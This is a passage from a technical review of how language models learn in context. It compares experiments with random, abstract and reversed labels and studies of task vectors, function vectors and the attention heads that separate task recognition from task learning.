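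Min and colleagues had noticed some of this too. When they drew random labels in the same proportions as the true ones, the average performance loss for GPT-J with channel prediction fell from 5.0 to 3.5 points. The two papers' measurements are therefore largely compatible, but the claim that correct labels barely matter is too general.

### Meaningless labels, larger models and more demonstrations

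Random labels can show how well a model performs without a consistent pairing of inputs and labels, but not how much it could learn from one. Pan and colleagues therefore compared correct labels with both random labels and abstract ones, mainly numbers. They tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) on 16 classification datasets, with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations in each prompt.

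With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models got larger and prompts included more demonstrations. Even the smallest models did better than guessing after eight demonstrations, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, but large models improved with both size and number of demonstrations. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with abstract labels than with random ones. At 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were already as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones, but the largest LLaMA model was not.

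This explains another part of Min and colleagues' result. Most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and they usually gave each one 16 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also found a small gap in accuracy between correct and random labels in small models with few demonstrations. The gap widened in larger models because accuracy rose with correct labels but not with random ones.

GPT-3 seems to be an exception, since Min and colleagues found that random labels had little effect on it too. But they tested it on only three classification datasets, which covered paraphrases, entailment and hateful tweets. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-NeoX scored between 54% and 58% on these datasets with correct labels, so the datasets were probably poor tests of whether a large model uses the pairing of inputs and labels.

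In Pan and colleagues' comparison, the prompts with correct or random labels contained wording such as "The sentiment is" or "Is this hate speech?", while the prompts with abstract labels had only minimal wording. The difference in scores therefore reflects the loss of this wording as well as the change of labels. Some of the accuracy with random labels may also come from the wording rather than the demonstrations, because a question like "Is this hate speech?" already states the task.

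Some meaningless labels are easier for models to use than others. Letters and numbers worked better than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common in pretraining data. Yoo and colleagues also found that letters and numbers worked better than random words, which may bring in unrelated associations. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on entailment tasks than on sentiment tasks, which are easier. A model with some ability to learn new mappings can therefore still score low because the labels are awkward or the task is hard.

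### Reversed labels and model size

Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed an increasing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class. For tasks with two labels, this is twice the total number of demonstrations that Min and colleagues used. In Wei and colleagues' scoring, accuracy below 50% means a model is following the reversed labels.

Reversing every label in the demonstrations cut the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. PaLM, a Google base model, fell to 31% at its lowest. Small models' accuracy changed much less and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges with scale.

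In one exception, accuracy fell in models of every size when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. In another, the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50% on average. This result is ambiguous because a model could reach 50% by ignoring both the labels' meaning and their pairing with the inputs, or by giving the two equal weight.

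A model that fails to follow reversed labels may still be able to learn a new mapping. Wei and colleagues tested models on film reviews with reversed labels, counting the reversed answer as correct, and with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". In one extreme case, text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with "foo" and "bar". It could learn from the demonstrations, but not when the labels contradicted the meaning of "positive" and "negative". Most models did better with meaningless labels than with reversed ones. Reversed labels therefore test both whether a model can learn a mapping and whether it can override what it already knows.

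Wei and colleagues' results with "foo" and "bar" otherwise agree with those of Pan and colleagues. Larger models lost less accuracy when the labels had no meaning, and extra demonstrations helped them more. On entailment, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the version with 540 billion did much better. The largest models also depended less on close matches between the demonstrations and the test items. When the demonstrations and the test reviews came from different film review datasets, text-ada-001's accuracy with meaningless labels fell from 80% to as low as 44%, but text-davinci-001's didn't fall significantly.

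The two papers conflict over the largest GPT-3 model, davinci. Pan and colleagues found that after 16 demonstrations it was as accurate with abstract labels as with correct ones. Wei and colleagues found that meaningless labels often reduced its accuracy more than that of the smaller GPT-3 models. This fits their earlier decision to group davinci with small models, which they made because its accuracy didn't fall significantly below guessing even when all the labels were reversed. Model size can't explain the conflict, but the datasets, wording and labels all differed, and Wei and colleagues used only 100 test items per dataset. Abstract labels can also match correct ones more easily on tasks where the model scores low even with correct labels. Nobody has run the two designs side by side to see which of these differences matters.

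The wording can even make learning harder. Wei and colleagues replaced "Input:" and "Output:" with wording that fits the task, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", while keeping the meaningless labels. This made the smallest of three Codex models (OpenAI models trained on code) less accurate on all three datasets tested, but had little effect on the largest. Perhaps words that suggest a familiar task encourage small models to rely on what they already know. If so, Pan and colleagues' minimal wording might have helped small models with abstract labels as well as depriving them of useful information.

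### How instruction fine-tuning changes the balance

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version trained further on instructions. With meaningless labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was 9.6 points more accurate than PaLM of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With reversed labels, however, no Flan-PaLM model fell below 50%. The extra training seems to have made the models better at using the input-label pairs when the labels were meaningless, but also more influenced by the meaning of labels that had one.

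MetaICL showed a similar tendency in Min and colleagues' experiments. It was trained on few-shot prompts with correct labels, yet random labels lowered its scores by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that this training encourages a model to use the simplest clues in the demonstrations, such as the layout, and to ignore the pairing of inputs with labels, which is harder to use.

Instruction fine-tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 belongs to an instruction-tuned family and followed them well. Wei and colleagues didn't compare the InstructGPT and GPT-3 families directly because they couldn't tell whether the two shared the same base models. The PaLM comparison is therefore better evidence of the effect of instruction fine-tuning, though it covers only one base model family and one kind of fine-tuning.

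### Probabilities and unfamiliar tasks

Most of these experiments measured only accuracy, or how often the model's top answer was right. If random labels reduce the probability of the correct answer from 95% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change, although the model is much less certain. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore also measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. In this example, it falls by 0.46.

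They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. On all nine tasks, LLaMA-2 70B gave the correct answer a lower log likelihood when the demonstrations had random labels than when they had correct ones. On film reviews the drop was 0.51, so the probability of the correct label was typically about 40% lower. Smaller models also got significantly worse on most tasks they could do with correct labels. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and was often less clear in accuracy than in log likelihood.

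These results violate Pan and colleagues' equation for pure recognition, but noisy labels could also produce them by making a model less confident about a familiar task. Kossen and colleagues mention that a capable model might also recognise that the answers are random and imitate the randomness.

Their test with private messages is more convincing. They asked the models to identify who wrote each of the messages two of the authors had sent each other. The models may well have learned in pretraining what authorship identification is. But the messages had never been public, so the models had to learn from the examples which style belonged to which person. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing and improved with more examples. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B failed. This contradicts Min and colleagues' expectation that in-context learning would fail when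 the model had not already learned the mapping from inputs to labels.

Kossen and colleagues also tested reversed labels. Their models could learn to give the reversed answers more often than chance but remained less certain than with normal labels, and this gap stopped shrinking before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first, but the advantage didn't last. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

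This conclusion is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that large models override the usual meaning of labels. Wei and colleagues count only the model's top answer, so a model that always gives the reversed answer a probability of 70% would have overridden the usual meaning by their measure, but not fully by Kossen and colleagues' measure.

Wei and colleagues state that small models don't change their predictions when the labels are reversed, but Kossen and colleagues say that their own results don't support this. The two studies used different models and different numbers of demonstrations, so both sets of measurements could be right. If they are, no particular number of parameters is a general threshold for following reversed labels.

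The position of the labels matters as well. Kossen and colleagues gave models a series of normal labels followed by an equal number of reversed ones, or the reversed labels first. The models favoured whichever rule came last. A wrong label just before the new question may therefore do more harm than one near the start of the prompt.

### One wrong label on a similar example

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, found that the effect of a wrong label also depends on which demonstration has it. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters and used six demonstrations per prompt. In the most extreme condition, one demonstration was the test item itself, with either the correct label or a wrong one.

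To judge whether a model had recognised the task, researchers translated its hidden states at the labels into words. For example, if a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, "capital" should rank near the top of those words at some layer. By this measure, the models recognised sentiment classification but not the question-type task.

On recognised tasks, random labels did little harm if none of the demonstrations resembled the test item. When the test item itself appeared with a wrong label, accuracy fell. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in pretraining. On tasks the models didn't recognise, they mostly copied the label of the demonstration that resembled the test item, and larger models did so more often.

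Differences between the prompts could explain why the result for recognised tasks looks like the reverse of Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models were more likely to follow wrong labels. When all the labels are reversed, they follow a consistent rule, and a model has to learn that rule to predict them. A single wrong label among five correct ones is more likely to be a mistake. A larger model could therefore reasonably follow the labels in the first case and ignore the wrong one in the second.

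Zhao and colleagues also found that, on recognised tasks, one demonstration worked much better than an instruction alone, while adding more, dissimilar demonstrations helped little. This supports the task recognition explanation, but the scoring probably exaggerates the gain from the first demonstration. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the model's entire vocabulary, so one demonstration can raise the score just by showing which words to use as answers.

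### Tests on newer models

Most of the models above are several years old. In newer small base models, examples and label meanings still pull against each other when the labels are reversed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the two effects separately in Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt has 12 demonstrations, for instance of words to sort into "animal" and "food", and appears once with the usual labels and once with the labels exchanged. The margin is the amount by which the model favours the answer that fits the examples, on a logarithmic scale. If R is the contribution of the examples and P that of the words' meaning, then

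```
margin with usual labels      =  R + P
margin with exchanged labels  =  R − P
```

R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. In all three models, R was between 2.7 and 2.9 and P was between 2.2 and 2.7. With R = 2.8 and P = 2.6, the margin for the usual labels is 5.4, or odds of about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer. For flipped labels it is only 0.2, close to even odds. So for these models, a score near 50% with flipped labels means that two strong influences cancel out, not that the model has ignored the examples.

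The same measurements suggest that meaningless labels can make learning look weaker than it is. The total margin was about three times as large with meaningful labels as with meaningless ones, which implies a margin of roughly 1.8 with meaningless labels. The examples contribute 2.8 when the labels are real words, so they seem to have more influence when the labels mean something.

Other recent papers disagree about whether small models can follow reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that all its models, including non-transformer models with about 1.3 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks about a given text. The subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* states that small models cannot flip their labels, and the paper cites earlier work in which even hundreds of examples often weren't enough to make them do so.

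The difference may be partly due to scoring. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* counts the reversed answer as correct and reports that accuracy improves as examples are added. A model that rises from 20% to 45% on this measure has clearly used the examples, but it still gives the usual answer more often than the reversed one.

With enough examples, reversed labels can sometimes work as well as the original ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) applies in-context learning to detecting advertising for illicit goods and services. Reversed and abstract labels did poorly at first, but in one setting they caught up with the original labels as the number of examples grew, and slightly outperformed them. In another setting, where the mapping was more complex, abstract labels stayed well behind at every number of examples tested. These results fit Pan and colleagues' findings that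 more demonstrations help with abstract labels and that harder tasks slow the improvement. They also show that the lasting disadvantage Kossen and colleagues found for reversed labels doesn't appear in every case, at least in overall performance.

The effect of wrong answers still varies greatly between models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gives accuracy at several percentages, which appear to be the share of correct demonstrations. Some of its results are:

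| Model | No demonstrations | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 93.6 | 62.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 81.8 | 80.8 | 91.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 71.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 79.1 | 37.3 | 90.5 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 26.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 74.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

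Qwen3.5 27B behaves much as task recognition predicts, since it is more accurate with entirely wrong demonstrations than with none. Qwen2.5 32B, a model of similar size, does very well when half the demonstrations are correct but falls to 37.3% accuracy when none are. This is closer to Wei and colleagues' description of large models, which follow consistently wrong labels. The 2B model gets worse as more demonstrations become correct, which neither explanation predicts. Size alone doesn't determine how a model responds, even within one family.

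Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can also have different effects, so the number of wrong labels in a prompt is not enough to predict how much harm they will do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model produces its own labels for a dataset, some of them wrong. The researchers made a second set by changing correct labels at random until its accuracy matched the first. In prompts with many demonstrations, Llama base models always did substantially better with the model's own labels. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. Unlike random mistakes, the model's own mistakes may be consistent with a task it already knows.

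## Whether one internal vector carries the task

Experiments on labels compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In 2023, two groups looked inside the model instead, and each found that a single vector, taken while the model reads demonstrations, can make it do the task in a run without demonstrations. The vector seems to select a function already stored in the weights, which would support task recognition, but it could also hold a mapping that the model has only just worked out from the prompt.

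### Two ways to extract a vector

Suppose that the task is to name a country's capital:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Peru → Lima
Kenya →
```

Whatever the model has gathered about the task has to end up in the hidden state of the last arrow, which in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, transplanted it as follows:

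1. Run the model on the prompt above and save the hidden state of the last arrow at some middle layer. This is the task vector.
2. Start a new run with only "Egypt →", without demonstrations.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the hidden state of the arrow with the task vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is "Cairo".

The first run uses Kenya as a dummy query because, if it used Egypt, the saved vector might already contain "Cairo". In the second run, the later layers can still attend to the word "Egypt", but the prompt contains no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer for each model by testing every layer on separate data. The table shows percentage accuracies on the capital task.

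| Model | No demonstrations | Task vector | Full few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 19 | 72 | 80 |
| LLaMA 7B | 28 | 82 | 80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 21 | 76 | 82 |

They tested seven models on 18 tasks, including translation, verb forms and simple operations on letters. On average, the models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy with the vector, but reached only 10–20% accuracy with neither the vector nor demonstrations. The vector worked much less well on some tasks. For example, GPT-J converted letters to lower case correctly 100% of the time with demonstrations but only 46% with the vector.

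In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations in the prompt but inserted a vector from a different task. When the prompt showed verbs in the past tense and the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. So the later layers mostly use the vector even when they could attend to the demonstrations directly.

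Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads instead of a whole hidden state:

1. Run the model on many capital prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the capitals among the demonstrations, so that France might go with Lima, and record the probability of the right answer.
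3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 25%, the head's effect is 15 points.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and choose the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs on the capital prompts. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the function vector to the last token's hidden state in a prompt without demonstrations, about a third of the way through the layers.

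Todd and colleagues chose 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. The next table gives average accuracy on six tasks, in percent. They counted only questions that the model gets right with ten correct demonstrations, so the figures are roughly the share of few-shot performance that the vector recovers.

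| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled answers | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector for capitals scored 83% without demonstrations, while the one for past tenses scored only 20%. Adding an average of the whole hidden state, which is closer to Hendel and colleagues' vector, raised GPT-J's score only to 9.5%. This doesn't show that function vectors work better in general, because Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state instead of adding to it and search for the best layer.

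Inserting a vector shows what it can do, but not whether the model normally relies on it. To test this, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models. Few-shot accuracy fell far more than when they disabled induction heads, so the function-vector heads do matter in ordinary few-shot prompts. Small transformers trained from scratch can also form task vectors. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a vector counts as formed only if accuracy with it beats zero-shot accuracy and comes close to few-shot accuracy.

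### Why this looks like recognition

Three demonstrations that pair France, Japan and Peru with their capitals don't contain the capital of Egypt, so the model must have that fact in its weights. The vector only has to indicate which fact about Egypt to retrieve. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a computer program, which point to a procedure without containing it. They support this comparison with the finding that adding a vector in the last layers, where little computation remains for it to trigger, has little effect.

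Their vectors also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with Amsterdam when given the capital vector. A vector extracted from single English words and their French translations sometimes made the model translate the entire sentence. The demonstrations contained no sentences, so the vector seems to have brought out a broader ability to translate.

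Both groups also converted their vectors into words by reading them as if they were the model's final hidden state. For LLaMA 13B, the French-to-English vector gave "English" and "translate" among its top words, though neither was in the prompt. But for Pythia 12B, the capital vector gave mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in". Todd and colleagues then rebuilt their vectors from the top 100 words alone. The rebuilt capital vector still scored 58%, but the one for antonyms fell from 48% to 5%, so a function vector is more than a list of possible answers.

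In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the recognition reading into a theory. In their account, the model retrieves a vector for "capital" and adds it to the vector for "China", and the sum lies close to the vector for "Beijing". They prove that a simplified transformer can learn to do this from question-and-answer text. Their artificial data contain a fixed set of task concepts, each with its own vector, so the theory assumes that there are stored tasks to recognise. They also limit their claim to facts with one-token answers.

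The choice of tasks is the main weakness in the argument for recognition. A vector for capitals or French words can do little except select a task the model already knows, because no short prompt could teach either. Hendel and colleagues themselves describe the first half of the process as a learning algorithm, which compresses the demonstrations into the parameters of a function. In linear regression, those parameters are a short vector of fitted weights, which Akyürek and colleagues could read from a network's hidden states. Both explanations therefore predict that a short vector can carry a task.

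The results with shuffled prompts are evidence against pure recognition in Pan and colleagues' strict sense. GPT-J answered only 39% of the questions after the shuffle, although the prompts contained the same countries and capitals. Adding the function vector raised this to 91%, so the vector must contain information that depends on how countries and capitals are paired. This could still be recognition on the looser Bayesian account, since pairs such as France and Lima are poor evidence that the task is to name capitals.

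### Vectors for rules that the examples set

A rule that conflicts with a model's usual behavior provides a more informative test. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses addition in which every answer is one too high, the same rule that Lin and Lee gave GPT-4. Each head in a small group contributes a different part of the signal, and their combined outputs add one to the sum. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models went back to ordinary addition. So the outputs of a few heads can carry a change that the examples impose on a familiar task.

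The models may simply be combining two functions that they already had, though. Todd and colleagues found that some function vectors can be combined by simple arithmetic:

```
capital of the last country in a list  =  capital of the first country

+ copy the last item

− copy the first item
```

With the combined vector, GPT-J named the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% with a vector extracted directly from that task and 32% with ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word of a list into French, where GPT-J scored 6% with the combined vector and 45% with demonstrations.

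Wessel tested function vectors for two abstract rules in Gemma 2 2B. In ABA, the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Adding the vector raised accuracy without demonstrations from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB, while random vectors of the same length lowered it to 0.5%. The vector wasn't enough by itself, since accuracy reached only 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB when the heads that read out the answer were disabled. These results fit the idea that the vector refers to a stored procedure, in this case a pattern that applies to any items rather than a store of facts. However, two simple patterns are limited evidence, and pretraining text must contain many examples of both.

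A more decisive experiment would extract a vector from a prompt whose labels are randomly assigned symbols, and check whether the vector produces the right symbols for new inputs. If it did, the vector would have to contain the symbol assignment.

Another problem for the idea that the vector refers to a stored concept is that the same concept can give very different vectors depending on the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated in direction, when they come from different formats such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A different set of heads gives vectors that are more stable across formats, but those heads don't drive few-shot performance. Todd and colleagues had found their vectors fairly robust, with an average of 40% across 20 other prompt templates. The two results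 are compatible, because a vector can work in a new format even if that format would have produced a different vector. But they suggest that a function vector specifies how to answer as well as which concept to use.

### Whether a task vector acts like one demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations rather than a reference, and that the later layers use it as if it were a single demonstration. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, the simplified kind that can carry out gradient descent.

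The theory predicts that certain tasks will fail. In such a transformer, a single demonstration with input a and answer b gives the mapping W = b·aᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of b. Now suppose that a task runs in both directions, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". If x and y are the vectors for the two letters, W has to turn x into y and y into x:

```
y = W·x  and  x = W·y      →   x and y are both multiples of b
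W multiplies b by a number c   →   y = c·x  and  x = c·y
therefore                      c² = 1,  so  y = x  or  y = −x
```

A single demonstration can therefore represent a two-way task only if the answer equals the input or is its exact negative. Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on LLaMA 7B, using ten demonstrations. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | One way: prompt | One way: vector | Both ways: prompt | Both ways: vector |
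|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| English to Italian | 84 | 78 | 70 | 47 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |

With the vector for switching case, the model gave the right letter but chose its case almost at random. It didn't have this problem with the full prompt, so it can get something from the demonstrations that the vector doesn't contain. Copying and antonyms worked, as the theory predicts for y = x and y = −x.

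If the theory is right, task vectors support the learning explanation, since the later layers fit a mapping to the vector as they would to an example. But a reference to a stored function would produce much the same pattern. Copying and finding opposites are more common tasks than "translate into whichever language this isn't", so a model may well have stored them whole. The match with antonyms is also loose, because the vector for "sad" is not the negative of the vector for "happy".

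In Dong and colleagues' results for LLaMA 13B, a task vector can also do better than one ordinary demonstration. The vector scored 85% on linguistic tasks and 74% on translation, while a prompt with a single example scored 56% and 58%. The two were about equal on factual knowledge. Perhaps the vector can do better because it blends ten demonstrations, which together make a better example than any one of them.

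A transplant may also fail because of the extraction method. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains a vector directly by gradient descent, and the trained vectors outperform extracted ones on classification and text generation. A single vector can therefore carry more than the extraction methods capture. But the training uses labelled data from outside the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model would build such a vector from demonstrations.

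### Where in the prompt the vector forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked when a model has a usable task vector. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on prompts that alternate lines such as "Q: Germany" and "A: Berlin". A vector from the colon just before the answer worked well in most tasks. Vectors from the other layout tokens, such as "Q" and the line break, had almost no effect.

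Yet a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the hidden state of almost any of those same tokens. It could also do this within a group of tasks that shared the same vocabulary, so it wasn't relying only on typical words. A hidden state can evidently identify a task without being enough to make the model do it. Inserting a vector therefore tests for more than recognition in the sense of telling tasks apart.

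The vectors improved with up to 32 demonstrations, roughly in step with few-shot accuracy. This could reflect learning or growing certainty about a known task. Two of the 14 tasks were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. On these, few-shot accuracy improved substantially with more examples, but the vector recovered less than half of it. Counting is familiar, so novelty can't explain the failure. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which a single vector may not capture.

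A single vector was also not enough when the answer had several distinct parts. If the demonstrations showed a different operation for each word in a list, the vector from the colon covered only the first operation. Usable representations of the later operations formed at the commas before them, but inserting vectors at the commas alone didn't restore the whole task. Hendel and colleagues had used only one-token answers, so their success rates are weak evidence about longer answers, such as an assistant's reply.

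### How the demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, traced how individual demonstrations contribute to a function vector. They let the last token attend to only one demonstration and the new question, and extracted the vector that resulted. After doing this for each demonstration, they fitted a weighted sum to the vector v from the full prompt:

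```
v  ≈  w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + ... + w_n·v_n
```

Here v_i is the vector from demonstration i, and the weights w_i are the same for a whole batch of prompts. The sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vectors on average, and inserting it recovered most of the full vectors' effect on accuracy.

The researchers then mixed ambiguous demonstrations, such as "cut → cut", which fits both the past tense and plain copying, with clear ones, such as "go → went", which fits only the past tense. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three were clear. When the researchers blocked the flow of information between demonstrations, the clear ones received 32% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples, close to the 30% they would get if attention were spread equally. With the normal flow, they received 61%. A model therefore seems to compare its demonstrations with each other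 and rely more on those that make the task clear.

Both explanations are compatible with the contributions adding up. A gradient step is a sum over demonstrations, and the Bayesian evidence for a known task is also a sum on a logarithmic scale. The extra weight on clear examples fits recognition better, because "go → went" is strong evidence that the task is past tense rather than copying, while "cut → cut" is almost no evidence. In the simplest gradient-descent construction, a demonstration's weight depends instead on how similar its input is to the new one. Wang and colleagues tested what the weighting depends on by changing the text that the last token had attended to. Swapping in demonstrations from an unrelated task usually disrupted the preference for clear examples, while changing the new question mostly reduced the total attention to examples. The exception was capitalisation, where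 the question mattered more.

This is good evidence that choosing between candidate tasks is a large part of what these heads do. But Wang and colleagues tested simple word tasks that the models already knew, and a model learning a task from the demonstrations would also benefit from giving more weight to informative examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding up demonstrations may also average out some of the noise from random labels, which would help explain Min and colleagues' results, but they haven't tested this.

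The sum can hide opposing effects from different heads, so a small total effect might conceal two large ones. Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models support the right answer while others suppress it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. The same heads can help in another task, so they aren't simply defective. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* avoids mixing recognition heads with learning heads by building a separate vector from each group.

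### How much of a new concept the model recovers

If demonstrations give a model a compact representation of a new rule, one might expect it to be able to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Prediction* using artificial concepts. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and the label depended on at most four of them. For instance, the label might be positive only if the second attribute is high and the fifth is not low. The prompts contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to rule out every other concept of the same form.

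Four instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, predicted new labels with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to state the concept, the rules they gave were right on only 50% to 63% of the same inputs. No model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them. Naming the relevant attributes in the prompt often didn't help, but also giving their permitted values usually led the models to the right concept or close to it.

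The experimenters generated these concepts themselves, so recognising a known task can't easily explain accuracy well above chance. The models must have used how the examples pair inputs with labels. But they could have reached the same moderate accuracy by comparing each new input with similar examples instead of working out a rule, and then no single vector would need to summarise the demonstrations.

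The models may also have had the rule internally but been unable to put it into words. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to state concepts and to predict labels, and it then stated the right concept in 97% of cases and predicted new labels with 98% accuracy. When they trained it only to state concepts, its predictions were no better than guessing, so a model can learn to state a concept without being able to apply it. To find out what the models without this training had inferred, researchers would need to extract task vectors from these prompts and test which attributes affect the answers once the demonstrations are removed.

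## Whether recognition and learning use different attention heads

Function vectors come from a small group of attention heads, which Todd and colleagues chose by how much each head raises the probability of the right answer. A head can raise it by making the model answer with one of the labels at all, or by favouring the right label over the wrong ones. Haolin Yang, Hakaze Cho and Naoya Inoue measured the two effects separately in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They call the first task recognition and the second task learning, and conclude that largely different heads produce them.

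### Scoring a head by its output

Every attention head and every MLP (a layer that processes each token on its own) adds its output to the hidden state of a prompt's last token. The model scores a possible next word by multiplying the final hidden state by that word's output vector, so multiplying one head's output by the same vector gives roughly that head's contribution to the score.

The output vectors of "positive" and "negative" define a plane. Yang and colleagues project a head's output, a, onto this plane and compute two scores:

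```
recognition score  =  length of P·a

learning score     =  average over wrong labels of  a·(u_correct − u_wrong)
                      / length of P·a
```

P·a is the projection, and each u is a label's output vector. With more than two labels, the plane becomes a higher-dimensional space.

Suppose hidden states have only three numbers, the output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1, 0) for "negative", and "positive" is the correct label. The projection then keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

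| Head | Output | Effect on "positive" | Effect on "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 1) | +3 | +3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | (0.3, −0.3, 2) | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| C | (4, 2, 0) | +4 | +2 | 4.47 | 0.45 |

Head A raises both labels equally, so it only does recognition. Head B hardly affects the labels, but its small effect points exactly from "negative" to "positive", which gives it the highest possible learning score. Head C increases the lead of "positive" by 2, compared with 0.6 for head B, but gets a much lower learning score. Because of the division, this score depends only on the direction of a head's effect within the plane, not its size. The recognition score ignores the sign, so a head with the output (−3, −3, 1) scores the same as head A even though it makes both labels less likely.

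Yang and colleagues use a projection so that recognition also covers other words that could have been labels, such as "favourable" and "unfavourable". This works only if the output vectors of related words lie close to a common space. They checked 18 sentiment words, and each word's vector had a longer projection onto the space of the other 17 than onto the space of 17 random tokens.

### What happens without these heads

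The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, eight demonstrations per prompt and seven classification datasets with two to six labels. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues summed each head's scores over 50 prompts and selected the top 3% of heads on each score, or about 30 of the model's 1,024 heads per score.

Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers inside the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy also fell sharply, because an answer outside the set is always wrong. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of answers inside the label set by only about 10%. The model still usually answered with a label but was much worse at choosing the right one. Five other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern.

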